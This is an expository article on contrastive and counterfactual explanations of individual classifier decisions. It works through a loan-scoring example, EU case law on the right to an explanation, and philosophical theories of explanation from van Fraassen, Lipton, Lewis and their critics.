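# Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanations of Individual Model Decisions

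## What are contrastive and counterfactual explanations?

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations account for a single decision by a computer model, such as the refusal of one person's loan application. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the output. A contrastive explanation explains why the model gave one output rather than another. Neither kind covers how the model behaves in general, and both are usually short enough to fit in a letter. Interest in them comes mainly from lending, hiring, bail and medicine, where institutions now rely on models that are too complicated to explain in full or that their owners keep secret.

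### Classifiers and the loan example

Most of the models in question are classifiers, which assign each case to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. The classifier's inputs are the case's features, such as the applicant's income. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) formally defines a classifier as a function that assigns a class to every complete combination of feature values. The sets of features and classes are finite, with at least two classes and at least two possible values for each feature. The definition doesn't specify how the function works, so it may be a one-line formula or a neural network, which is a set of simple, connected computing units whose connection strengths ("weights") an algorithm has tuned on past examples.

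Suppose a bank scores each loan applicant by taking their income, adding four times their years in their present job, and subtracting twice their debts. Income and debts are in thousands of euros. The bank lends if the score is at least 40.

Approve if income + 4 × years in job − 2 × debts ≥ 40

Ana has an income of 30, has been in her job for 2 years and owes 5. Her score is 30 + 8 − 10 = 28, which is 12 short of the 40 she needs, so the bank refuses her. Raising her income to 42 would alone bring her to 40. So would having 5 years in the job, because three more years add 12 points. Clearing her debts would add only 10, which is not enough, but if she also earned 32 she would just get the loan. Two other applicants, Ben and Cara, got the loan. Ben has the same income and debts as Ana but has been in his job for 5 years. Cara has the same debts and 2 years in the job but earns 42.

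| Case | Income | Years in job | Debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 2 | 5 | 28 | refuse |
| Ana with no debts | 30 | 2 | 0 | 38 | refuse |
| Ana with no debts and income 32 | 32 | 2 | 0 | 40 | approve |
| Ben | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 | approve |
| Cara | 42 | 2 | 5 | 40 | approve |

We can picture each applicant as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary separates the inputs that get one output from those that get another. For this bank, it is the flat plane of points that score exactly 40. Ben and Cara lie on it, and Ana lies on the refusal side. A neural network's boundary can bend and fold in ways that no one could describe with a one-line formula.

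### Why a decision may need explaining

If the bank published its formula, Ana could do the sum herself. One possible obstacle is complexity. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, built a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The network has 941 weights, even though it uses only three inputs, the same number as the bank's formula. Larger models have millions of interacting values, and a person who received the whole list would not understand a refusal any better.

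The other obstacle is secrecy. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The firm claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court that heard her case thought this information, if anything, suggested good credit. A court-appointed expert proposed that the firm disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

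The case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The judges said that neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Austrian court might accept a simpler explanation that told the customer how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is the kind of information a counterfactual explanation gives.

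### The two forms of explanation

A counterfactual explanation for Ana could be "If your income had been 42, you would have been approved." Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned its output because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different output if those variables had had other values and all the others had stayed constant. In Ana's explanation, only her income changes, while her years in the job stay at 2 and her debts at 5.

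A counterfactual is valid if the model returns the other output for the changed input, and anyone with access to the model can check this by running it. "If you had had no debts, you would have been approved" has the right form but is false, because 38 is below 40.

A contrastive explanation answers a question that compares the fact, which is the output that occurred, with a foil, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. Ana may ask why the bank refused her rather than approving her, or why it refused her when it approved someone else. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) distinguishes these two kinds of question. In the first, the foil is only imagined, while in the second it happened in another case. If Ana asks about Ben, who has the same income and debts, the answer is that he was approved because he had been in his job longer. If she asks about Cara, the answer is Cara's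 higher income, and years in the job are not part of it. The right explanation changes with the comparison, even though the bank made one decision about Ana using one formula.

In this example, the contrastive and counterfactual explanations pick out the same differences. Ben's features are exactly what Ana's would be with three more years in her job, and Cara's are what Ana's would be with 12 more in income. This overlap helps explain why people often conflate the two. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes this confusion and adds that the distinction holds when a model has many classes but is less clear when it has two.

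A toy classifier from Amgoud and Cooper shows the difference. It chooses an outing for a friend based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. For a friend who likes climbing, it chooses "mountain" on a mild day and would have chosen "beach" on a hot one. For a friend who prefers reading, it would have chosen "cinema" on the mild day. An explanation of why it chose the mountain rather than the beach must mention the temperature. The friend's liking for climbing can explain why it chose the mountain rather than the cinema. A question's contrast class is the set of alternatives it concerns, including the fact, and here it can contain three outings. "Had it not been mild, the outing would have been different" is a true counterfactual (freezing weather would have led to the cinema), but it doesn't specify a foil, so it is unclear which of the two questions it answers. Ana's contrast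 class contains only refusal and approval, so any change that removes one produces the other.

### Feature weights and inner workings

Many other methods explain a decision with a list of feature weights, which are numbers showing how strongly each feature affects the output. (These are different from the connection weights inside a neural network.) For the bank's formula, the weights are 1 for income, 4 for years in the job and −2 for debts. They are correct, but Ana could not tell from them alone that she was 12 points short, or that paying off all her debts would not be enough. She would also need to know the threshold and calculate her score.

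With a complicated model the numbers are also only approximate, because many of these methods fit a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour near the case being explained. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can use it safely, but a loan applicant probably cannot. In an example they borrow, someone thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Hearing that it has three wings will not change their mind, since it may have lost one, but if they hear that it has two, they may well decide it is a fly. No single weight for "number of wings" fits both reactions. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it is just another input, and the model's output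 for that input is exact. They see its weakness as relevance, since one alternative case is of little use to a person who is concerned about something else.

A list of weights can also be longer than the question requires. Miller imagines an image classifier that correctly labels a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers, wings and feet all count towards that label, but magpies have these too. Someone who asks why the label is "crow" and not "magpie" only needs to know that magpies have white colouring and the bird in the picture does not.

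Wachter and colleagues observe that in earlier literature "explanation" usually meant an attempt to convey the internal state or logic of an algorithm, whereas a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on external facts. Ana can learn that an income of 42 would have been enough without learning that the bank multiplies years by four, or that it considers years at all. The bank can therefore answer her without revealing most of its formula. Wachter and colleagues thought this restriction acceptable because, they argued, none of their three aims for explanations requires an account of the internal logic. These aims were to help the affected person understand the decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what would have to change for a better result next time. Later literature calls the two practical aims contestability and recourse. Contestability means having enough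 information to demand that the bank revoke a past decision. Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision in future by acting, or advice on how to do so.

### A short history

During the 1980s Alan Garfinkel, Bas van Fraassen, Germund Hesslow, David Lewis and, at the end of the decade, Peter Lipton developed philosophical accounts in which a request for an explanation includes a contrast, often unspoken. Users of MYCIN, a medical expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s, could already ask it why it had not done something else. In the 2010s David Martens and Foster Provost looked for the words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it as adult content. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations as a general approach in 2017, with European data protection law in mind. In the same year Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial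 Intelligence*, used a survey of more than 250 publications to argue that computer scientists should adopt the contrastive view. The technical literature then grew quickly. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, listed more than fifty methods from 2014 to 2020, only four of them earlier than that of Wachter and colleagues. Methods are still difficult to compare fairly, which *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 widely used methods on 18 datasets, attributes to differing data splits, models and measures. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual, of which nearly all existing methods produce the same one.

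### What the loan example leaves open

The bank has to choose which explanation to send Ana, because its formula allows many changes that would have reversed the decision. An income of 42 would have been enough, as would five years in the job, no debts and an income of 32, an income of 38 with three years in the job, or any of endless other combinations. A common answer is to report the smallest change. This requires a distance, a measure of how far the changed input is from the original, but euros and years have no common unit. If the bank counts in thousands of euros and in years, the longer employment is 3 away from Ana and the higher income is 12 away. If it counts employment in months, the distances are 36 and 12, and the higher income becomes the smaller change. Wachter and colleagues accept that the nearest alternative may not be the most helpful and recommend giving several, but someone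 still has to choose which ones to give.

The sentence "had your income been 42" is also ambiguous, because it is true by arithmetic as a remark about the formula but may be false as a remark about Ana's life. If she reached 42 by moving to a new employer, her years in the job would fall to 0, her score would be 42 − 10 = 32, and the bank would refuse her again. Karimi and colleagues separate the question of what profile would have got the loan from the question of what actions would have led to that profile. The second question cannot be answered without knowing how the features affect one another. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) notes that "counterfactual explanation" in this field means the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction, and that "counterfactual" has a quite distinct meaning in research on causation.

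The sentence may not even explain the refusal. Suppose a second bank approves anyone with an income of at least 42 and ignores everything else. It would refuse Ana and could truthfully send her the same sentence, although it would also refuse Ben. Ana could not tell from the letter alone which rule her bank used. Her own bank could also have truthfully written about her two years in the job instead, and it is not obvious that she would have learned from either letter why it refused her.

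## What does a why-question about a model's output ask?

"Why was I refused?" can express several questions, and the bank must settle which one Ana means before it can judge an answer. Bas van Fraassen (1980) built a theory on this point in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. He defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and held that the words of the question rarely determine what the person wants to know, so the rest has to come from the context.

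### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

One of van Fraassen's examples is the question "Why is this conductor warped?", asked in a power station. The topic is the statement to be explained, that the conductor is warped. The contrast class is a set of statements that includes the topic. The questioner may wonder why this conductor warped and not that one, or why it warped when it could have kept its shape. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts. An engineer who wants to know the events leading up to the warping might accept an account of moisture in the switches. If the engineer already knows those events, they may want to know the standing conditions that allowed them to cause the warping, such as a strong magnetic field. Someone who thinks the warp is deliberate may want to know its function. Formally, a question is a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩ of topic, contrast class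 and relevance relation, and a statement A is relevant if it bears R to the pair ⟨P, X⟩.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P and A are true, every other member of X is false, and A is relevant. For van Fraassen, the word "because" signals only that A is relevant. For example, he can answer "because the milkman's clatter woke me" if you ask what led to his getting up at seven, but not if you ask for his motive.

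Every why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that nothing else in its contrast class is true, and that at least one relevant statement is true. If accepted background knowledge contradicts any of these presuppositions, the right response is to correct the question. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, recounts van Fraassen's example of paresis, a disease that only a few people with untreated syphilis develop. John's syphilis explains why he has paresis and his brothers, who never had syphilis, do not. In the example, medicine cannot explain why John has paresis when most other people with untreated syphilis do not, so that question does not arise.

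### The questions Ana might be asking

Suppose, for these questions only, that the bank adds two options to its formula. It offers a smaller loan to anyone who scores from 35 to 39, and it sends any file whose documents contradict each other to a loan officer, whatever the score. Ana wants to know what in her file explains the refusal, but she could have any of three contrasts in mind.

| Why did the bank refuse Ana rather than… | Answer |
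|---|---|
| approve her? | She scored 28 and needed 40. An income of 42 would have been enough. |
| offer her a smaller loan? | She scored 28 and needed 35. Having no debts would have been enough. |
| send her file to a loan officer? | Her documents agreed with each other. |

Her debts could have made the difference between refusal and the smaller loan, but not between refusal and the full one. The answer about the loan officer doesn't involve her score.

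Even when the contrast between refusal and approval stays the same, the answer depends on the relevance relation. If Ana asks what in her file led to the refusal, the answer is her income of 30, her two years in the job and her debts of 5. If she asks what in the training data led to it, the answer concerns other people. Perhaps past borrowers with long service repaid more often, so an algorithm gave each year four points. If a manager wrote the formula by hand, there was no training data, and the bank should correct her question. If she asks which rule of the bank led to the refusal, the answer is that it grants the full loan only to people who score at least 40. "An income of 42 would have been enough" doesn't tell her where the four points came from or what the rule is.

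Standard counterfactual methods settle these matters without Ana's input. Wachter and colleagues' definition mentions only the values of the model's input variables, so a program built on it treats those values as the only possible reasons. The program usually fixes the contrast too. With two classes it takes the other one, and with more it often accepts any change of output. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) interprets "Why did the vehicle drive down road A?" as a contrast with its not driving down road A, although the questioner may have had a particular other road in mind. Ana would get the same sentence about an income of 42 whichever question she meant.

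### Contrasts within a case, between cases and over time

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sorted contrasts into three types, which *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) illustrates with examples. A P-contrast compares properties that one object might have, as in "Why is the sky blue rather than red?" An O-contrast compares objects, as when someone asks why a car is red while a bus is yellow. A T-contrast compares one object at different times, as when someone asks why water was liquid yesterday and is solid today.

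Ana makes a P-contrast when she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, and an O-contrast when she asks why it refused her but approved Ben. She makes a T-contrast when she asks why it refused her now but approved her three years ago. Suppose she had the same income and debts then, but had spent six years with her previous employer. Her score was 30 + 24 − 10 = 44, and the answer is that she changed jobs. Suppose instead that she scored 28 then too, and that the bank has since raised its threshold from 25 to 40. In that case, none of her features explains why the decision changed. A program that can only vary features would still return an income of 42, which correctly answers the P-contrast but not the T-contrast.

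### How good is an answer?

An answer may be true and relevant but still poor. Van Fraassen suggests judging an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over its rivals, and how it compares with other available answers. He says he is less confident of these tests than of the rest of his theory.

To favour the topic is to shift probability towards it and away from the rest of the contrast class. The person judging must first set aside the knowledge that the topic is true, because its probability would otherwise already be 1. If A and the remaining background together imply the topic and rule out its rivals, A gets the highest marks. Failing that, the topic's lead over its rivals matters more than its own probability. In van Fraassen's numerical example, ten events start with a probability of 0.099 each. After the answer, the topic has 0.090 and no rival has as much as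 0.001. The topic has become slightly less likely, but it now stands out. (Peter Lipton later asked for something else, a difference between the fact and the foil.)

For Ana, take the formula, her years in the job and her debts as background. Together with her income of 30, they imply a refusal, so income gets the highest marks for favouring the refusal. Her two years in the job do equally well if the background contains her income instead. Her debts do worse. The formula, her income and her years already imply a refusal, since she would score 38 even without debts, and van Fraassen doesn't allow the background to imply the fact to be explained. If we remove her income or her years from the background, debts of 5 can only make a refusal more likely. Favouring therefore ranks debts below the other two features, but it doesn't settle whether the bank should write to Ana about her income or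 her job. That depends on what we put in the background, and van Fraassen admits that he can say little about how to choose it.

When comparing answers, he also considers whether one makes another irrelevant. In a case he takes from Nancy Cartwright, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, so the answer "Janet is a woman" seems to favour her rejection. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women more often apply to departments with low admission rates. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex no longer affects the probability of her rejection. Her department "screens off" her sex, so it is the better answer.

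### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen also thought that context could reverse the direction of an explanation. Carl Hempel had earlier held that explaining a fact means deducing it from laws and other facts. Given the sun's elevation, we can deduce the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the length of the shadow. Only the first deduction seems to explain anything, but Hempel's account provides no way to distinguish the two.

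In van Fraassen's story, a guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace. His host, the Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette, one foot high for each of the 175 years since her birth. The tower's height and the sun's position explain the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In her version, the shadow explains the tower's height.

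A similar reversal could occur at a bank. Its threshold of 40 normally explains its refusals, but if a new employee asks why the threshold is 40, a manager might say that at that level the bank refuses half its applicants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports the obvious response that the Chevalier's desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. In the same way, the manager's wish to refuse half the applicants explains the threshold. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, adds that the story doesn't solve the original puzzle of why the shadow, the sun and the laws of optics fail to explain the height on their own. Cani concedes this but thinks van Fraassen successfully recast the problem. The critics seem right about the shadow, but the story still shows that a request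 for a purpose and a request for a physical cause need different answers, which is all we need for Ana's case.

### Can anything explain anything?

A more damaging objection is that van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limits on the relevance relation. Kitcher shows that, as a result, "because A" can be the only direct answer to "Why B?" for any two true statements A and B. This happens if the contrast class contains B and its negation, and the relevance relation holds only between A and that question's topic and contrast class. The definition would therefore let the bank explain why it refused Ana by saying that Vienna lies on the Danube.

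In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon also imagine someone asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, with astral influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the planets' positions would then qualify as an answer. They argue that van Fraassen must either let anything count as an explanation or constrain the relevance relation, and that constraining it would commit him to the view that theories have an objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies.

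Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that the critics misread van Fraassen. Elsewhere in his book he wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", so accepted science rules out astral influence before the questioner's interests are considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as plausible but notes that accepted science gives no guidance where scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something. Research on explaining AI models faces much the same problem, because people can agree on every output of a model and still disagree about what would explain one of them.

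### Fixing the relevance relation for AI systems

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose that the user should supply the relevance relation. The designer then builds a program that produces explanations of that kind, or shows that no such program is possible. A chemist whose neural network classifies molecules might want to see which part of the molecule is responsible, so the relation is between a part and the whole. A forensic expert might want a probability calculation recast as arguments. This prevents silly relations as long as the user has a sensible one in mind, and a chemist is more likely to have one than Ana is. For simplicity, Naik and Turán also reduce the contrast to "why this output and not something else", so the foil stays fixed.

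In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues object that this proposal leaves out the theory that explanations draw on in van Fraassen's account. Their algorithm builds such a theory of a model. It divides the model's inputs into labelled boxes that must match every output observed so far, and it revises a box when a new output contradicts it. Users can then answer different questions with the same set of boxes.

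In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for refusing a loan, but it explains as little as a parent's "because I said so". For them, a reason becomes an explanation if it suits the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way and is at least roughly true. They accept that almost anything might meet these conditions in some context, but still consider Thor's hammer a bad explanation of thunder because it is far from the truth. Rough truth seems too low a standard for counterfactuals, though, since the bank can check exactly whether an income of 42 would have been enough.

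Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* (2025), fix the relation themselves. In their model, "B because A" is true only if A is an actual cause of B, meaning a cause of that particular outcome. Context then determines which cause is worth mentioning. They measure the goodness of an answer by how much it improves the listener's choices:

Goodness = expected reward after hearing the answer − expected reward without it

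Suppose a thatched house burns during a drought, and Bob doesn't know whether the thatch alone caused the fire, the drought alone did, both were needed, or either would have been enough. He thinks these four possibilities are equally likely, and in fact both were needed. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one possibility, so they are equally informative. But Bob has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it. Replacing it is worth 0 to him, while keeping it is worth 1 if thatch doesn't cause fires and −1 if it does. After hearing about the thatch, he values keeping the roof at −1. After hearing about the drought, he values it at −1/3, because the thatch may still be harmless. In the model, people usually, but not always, pick the better option, so Bob is more likely to replace the roof if he hears about the thatch.

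This gives the bank a way to choose whether to cite Ana's income or her years in the job. If she is considering a new employer who would pay her 42, a letter about her income might encourage her to move, and the bank would refuse her again because her years in the job would fall to 0. A letter about those years could warn her of this. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a longer version of the same work, presents the fixed relation as an advance on van Fraassen, who had only illustrated relevance with examples. The drawback is that the bank needs to know what Ana is deciding. When a speaker doesn't know, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in a range of circumstances, and they favour citing the cause that would most often allow it. They leave open how to treat people who ask why but have no decision to make.

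## What makes the difference between the output and its alternative?

Even when the bank knows which contrast Ana has in mind, it has to decide which causes of the refusal to mention. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India to which both a drought and a lack of food reserves contributed. Which of these causes explains the famine depends on the foil. The drought may explain why there was a famine that year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves may explain why there was one in India and not in other countries.

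Lipton tested two accounts of how contrastive explanation works before proposing his own. Many of his test cases are compatible contrasts, in which the fact and the foil could both have happened. For example, Smith has paresis and Jones does not, but both could have had it. If Ana asks why the bank refused her and not Ben, her contrast is compatible because the bank could have refused them both. If she asks why it refused her rather than approving her, the contrast is incompatible.

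### The exclusion model

The words "rather than" suggest that the fact kept the foil from happening. On the exclusion model, we explain the fact by itself and then point out that it ruled out the foil. The bank could tell Ana that she scored 28 when she needed 40, and that it cannot both refuse and approve the same application.

Lipton objects that Smith's paresis did not protect Jones from the disease. The model therefore can't explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, although this is easy to explain if only Smith had syphilis. The model also fails for incompatible contrasts, because it implies that anything that explains the fact explains it equally well against every foil. But an explanation of why Johnson rather than Christie won a race may not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. Similarly, when the outing classifier chose the mountain, it ruled out both the beach and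 the cinema, but the friend's liking for climbing explains only the contrast with the cinema.

### Lewis's model

David Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, argued that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Nobody can tell the whole history, so people use contrasts to ask for the part that would not have belonged to the history of the alternative. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. That invitation would not have been a cause of a visit to Oxford. He also liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but this doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne over the others, because it would have been just as much a cause of his going to any of them.

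Nothing can explain why a chance process had one result rather than another, since the events leading up to it would have been the same either way. If a bank drew lots among applicants with equal scores, it could explain to the losers how the draw worked, but not why it drew someone else's name rather than theirs.

Lewis's model lets the explanation change with the foil, which Lipton counts in its favour, but it accepts too many explanations when the fact and foil are compatible. Suppose Smith and Jones both had syphilis. Smith's syphilis passes Lewis's test because it caused his paresis and would not have caused Jones's, yet it doesn't explain why only Smith developed paresis. Ana's income of 30 would also pass if she compared herself with Ben, since it contributed to her refusal and could not have contributed to his. But Ben earns 30 as well, so her income doesn't explain why their outcomes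 differed. The problem also arises for Lewis's own trip if Oxford invited him too.

The test could apply to kinds of cause instead of particular causes, but it could then reject a good explanation. An invitation would fail to explain Lewis's trip if Oxford had also sent one, because an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But if Lewis only goes where someone invites him, an invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford even if Oxford had in fact sent nothing. The revised test would therefore reject the invitation he did receive as an explanation of his trip.

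### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton's own account compares two things that actually happened, P and not-Q. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. If Smith got paresis and Jones didn't, P is Smith's paresis, Q is Jones's, and the history of not-Q is Jones's medical history. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones had no syphilis. Similarly, the Monash invitation explains why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford if Oxford didn't invite him.

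Lipton modelled this on the method of difference, John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century way of discovering causes. We compare a case in which an effect occurs with one in which it doesn't. If the cases share every possible cause except one, which is present only where the effect occurs, we may infer that it is a cause. Lipton uses the difference to choose among causes rather than to discover them. Miller later restated Lipton's condition for structural causal models, which are sets of equations in which some variables determine others.

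The condition gives the expected answers for Ana: her shorter time in the job when she asks about Ben, and her lower income when she asks about Cara.

Lipton's wording covers only causes that are present in Ana's case and missing from Ben's, but it is at least as natural to say that Ana lacks three years that Ben has. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, amend the condition so that the difference can be something present in either case and missing from the other. If Daisy's plant died because she didn't water it, the watering is missing from the dead plant's history and would have been present in a living plant's. Lavelle and colleagues concede that the choice of wording may sometimes be trivial, as when we blame an accident on an electrician's lack of experience or on his short time in the job.

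Allowing absences creates a new problem, because Ana lacks indefinitely many things that might have helped her. Lavelle and colleagues use the foil to limit which absences count. Daisy's failure to water the plant counts but the Queen's doesn't, because the alternative we have in mind is one in which Daisy looks after her own plants. Similarly, when Ana asks about Ben, her lack of an income of 42 isn't part of the answer, because Ben lacks it too.

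Lipton also asks how broadly we may describe a cause. Ana and Cara both have an income above 20, so that description doesn't distinguish them. "An income below 35" does, but it wrongly suggests that 36 would have been enough. Given Ana's other features, the description that fits the decision is "an income below 42". Finding the right description is easier for a classifier than for a disease, because anyone who can run the classifier can find where its output changes.

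### Dev and the problem of several differences

A fourth applicant, Dev, has the same income as Ana but has been in his job for 5 years and has no debts. He scores 30 + 20 − 0 = 50 and gets the loan. His score is 22 points higher than Ana's, 12 because he has been in his job longer and 10 because he has no debts. Ana's short time in her job and her debts both lowered her score, and Dev has neither disadvantage, so Lipton's condition seems to let the bank cite either. Lipton acknowledges that real cases seldom differ in only one respect, and he leaves open what an explanation should then include.

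Lavelle and colleagues describe a check called difference closure. We make the history of the fact like that of the foil and see whether the other outcome follows. If it doesn't, the proposed explanation is wrong. With Dev's 5 years in the job, Ana would score 40 and get the loan, but with his lack of debts she would score 38 and the bank would still refuse her. If Dev owed 5, he would score 40 and keep his loan, but with only 2 years in the job he would score 38 and lose it. Both checks support years in the job as the explanation.

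They agree only because of the numbers in this example. The table shows what would happen if Ana and Dev both earned slightly less or more.

| Income of both | Ana | Ana with Dev's years | Ana with Dev's debts | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 26, refuse | 38, refuse | 36, refuse | 48, approve |
| 30 | 28, refuse | 40, approve | 38, refuse | 50, approve |
| 32 | 30, refuse | 42, approve | 40, approve | 52, approve |

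At an income of 28, Ana would need both changes to get the loan, and Dev would lose his if he had either of her disadvantages. The bank would therefore have to cite the years and the debts together. At 32, either change would be enough for Ana, and Dev could take on either disadvantage and keep his loan. Each difference then explains the contrast on its own if we start from Ana, but neither does if we start from Dev.

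Lipton also leaves open whether the missing event must be one that would have caused the foil. On a simple version of this requirement, Ana's debts explain the contrast only if the same debts would have led the bank to refuse Dev's loan. At an income of 30, the requirement correctly excludes the debts. At 32, it also excludes the years, which leaves nothing to explain why the bank treated the two applicants differently.

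Differences can also work against each other. Suppose the bank approved someone who, like Ana, had 2 years in the job, but had an income of 50 and debts of 9, for a score of exactly 40. The higher income explains the approval, since the higher debts lowered the score. But if the bank told Ana only that this person earned 50, it would overstate what she needed, because an income of 42 would have been enough with her smaller debts.

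### When there is no second applicant

Ana may not know about Ben, Cara or Dev, and just ask why the bank refused her rather than approving her. Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but this explanation doesn't compare two thermometers. Similarly, when a classifier labels a picture "crow" rather than "magpie", there is only one picture and one calculation. Everything that led to the label "crow" is also part of the history of the picture not being labelled "magpie", so there is no second history from which something could be missing.

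It is also harder to say what counts as a corresponding event. Lipton notes that Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis is irrelevant to why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Two loan applicants are easy to compare, since one's income corresponds to the other's. But pixels in the same position may show a wing in one picture and sky in another, so comparing the pictures pixel by pixel would miss the white colouring that distinguishes a magpie. Someone has to decide that parts of birds are the relevant units to compare.

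Lavelle and colleagues say that in such cases we must construct a history for the foil, and that it is not always clear where this history should branch off from what happened. In one of their examples, Clover leaves the milk out because a phone call about a job interview distracts her. We could imagine that she put the milk back despite the call, or that the phone never rang. For Ana, the bank could start the foil's history from an application form listing an income of 42, or from an earlier career choice that would have led to that income.

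Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that the alternatives are more limited for a model than for events in general, because the model stays the same and has a fixed set of features. A program can therefore make up an applicant and compute the model's output for that applicant exactly. This supplies the missing second case, but the choice of applicant then determines the explanation. With an applicant like Cara, the explanation will be income, and with one like Ben, it will be years in the job. Lipton suspected that real comparison cases often stand in for imagined ones, and that when we ask about Jones we really want to know how Smith's past would have differed if he had stayed well.

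Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, reports a further restriction from Eric Barnes, who requires the fact and the foil to be possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. Two outputs of the same model meet this requirement. But if a loan officer had approved Ben by hand, the explanation might lie in the officer's judgement and not in Ben's five years. Khalifa also uses an example of Lipton's to argue that contrastive explanations need not be causal. If we throw a bundle of sticks into the air, more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal. This is a fact of geometry, much as it is a fact of arithmetic that 28 is less than 40.

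### Do contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones?

Some philosophers doubt that contrasts need a theory of their own. Ruben (1990), in *Explaining Explanation*, discusses the bank robber Willy Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Contrastivists conclude that every "why" contains an implicit "rather than". Ruben accepts contrastive language but denies that everything we explain is a contrast. He exempts Lewis from this criticism, because for Lewis a contrast only indicates which part of a non-contrastive answer someone wants.

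*Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) describes, among other proposals, Dennis Temple's view that we explain why P rather than Q by explaining why P and why not Q. In a two-class model, "refused and not approved" means the same as "refused", so Ana's question about why she was refused rather than approved becomes why she was refused. Ruben called the longer form "just a tedious pleonasm", and for this question he seems to be right. When Ana asks about Ben, however, the bank could meet Temple's requirement by sending her both calculations, 30 + 8 − 10 = 28 and 30 + 20 − 10 = 40, and leaving her to find the difference.

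The reduction works less well with more than two classes. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, observes that Donald Trump's majority of electoral votes explains why he became president in 2016, but not why he won rather than Hillary Clinton. Many classifiers similarly score every class and return the highest-scoring one. "Crow had the highest score" explains the label and rules out "magpie", but it doesn't mention white colouring.

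Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. If he is right, Temple's reduction is wrong to require that explaining the contrast include explaining the fact. Christopher Hitchcock's version avoids this objection by explaining P on the assumption that either P or Q is true. For the bird classifier, that would mean ignoring every class except "crow" and "magpie" and asking what separated their scores. Shan doubts that an explanation that relies on such an assumption is still non-contrastive.

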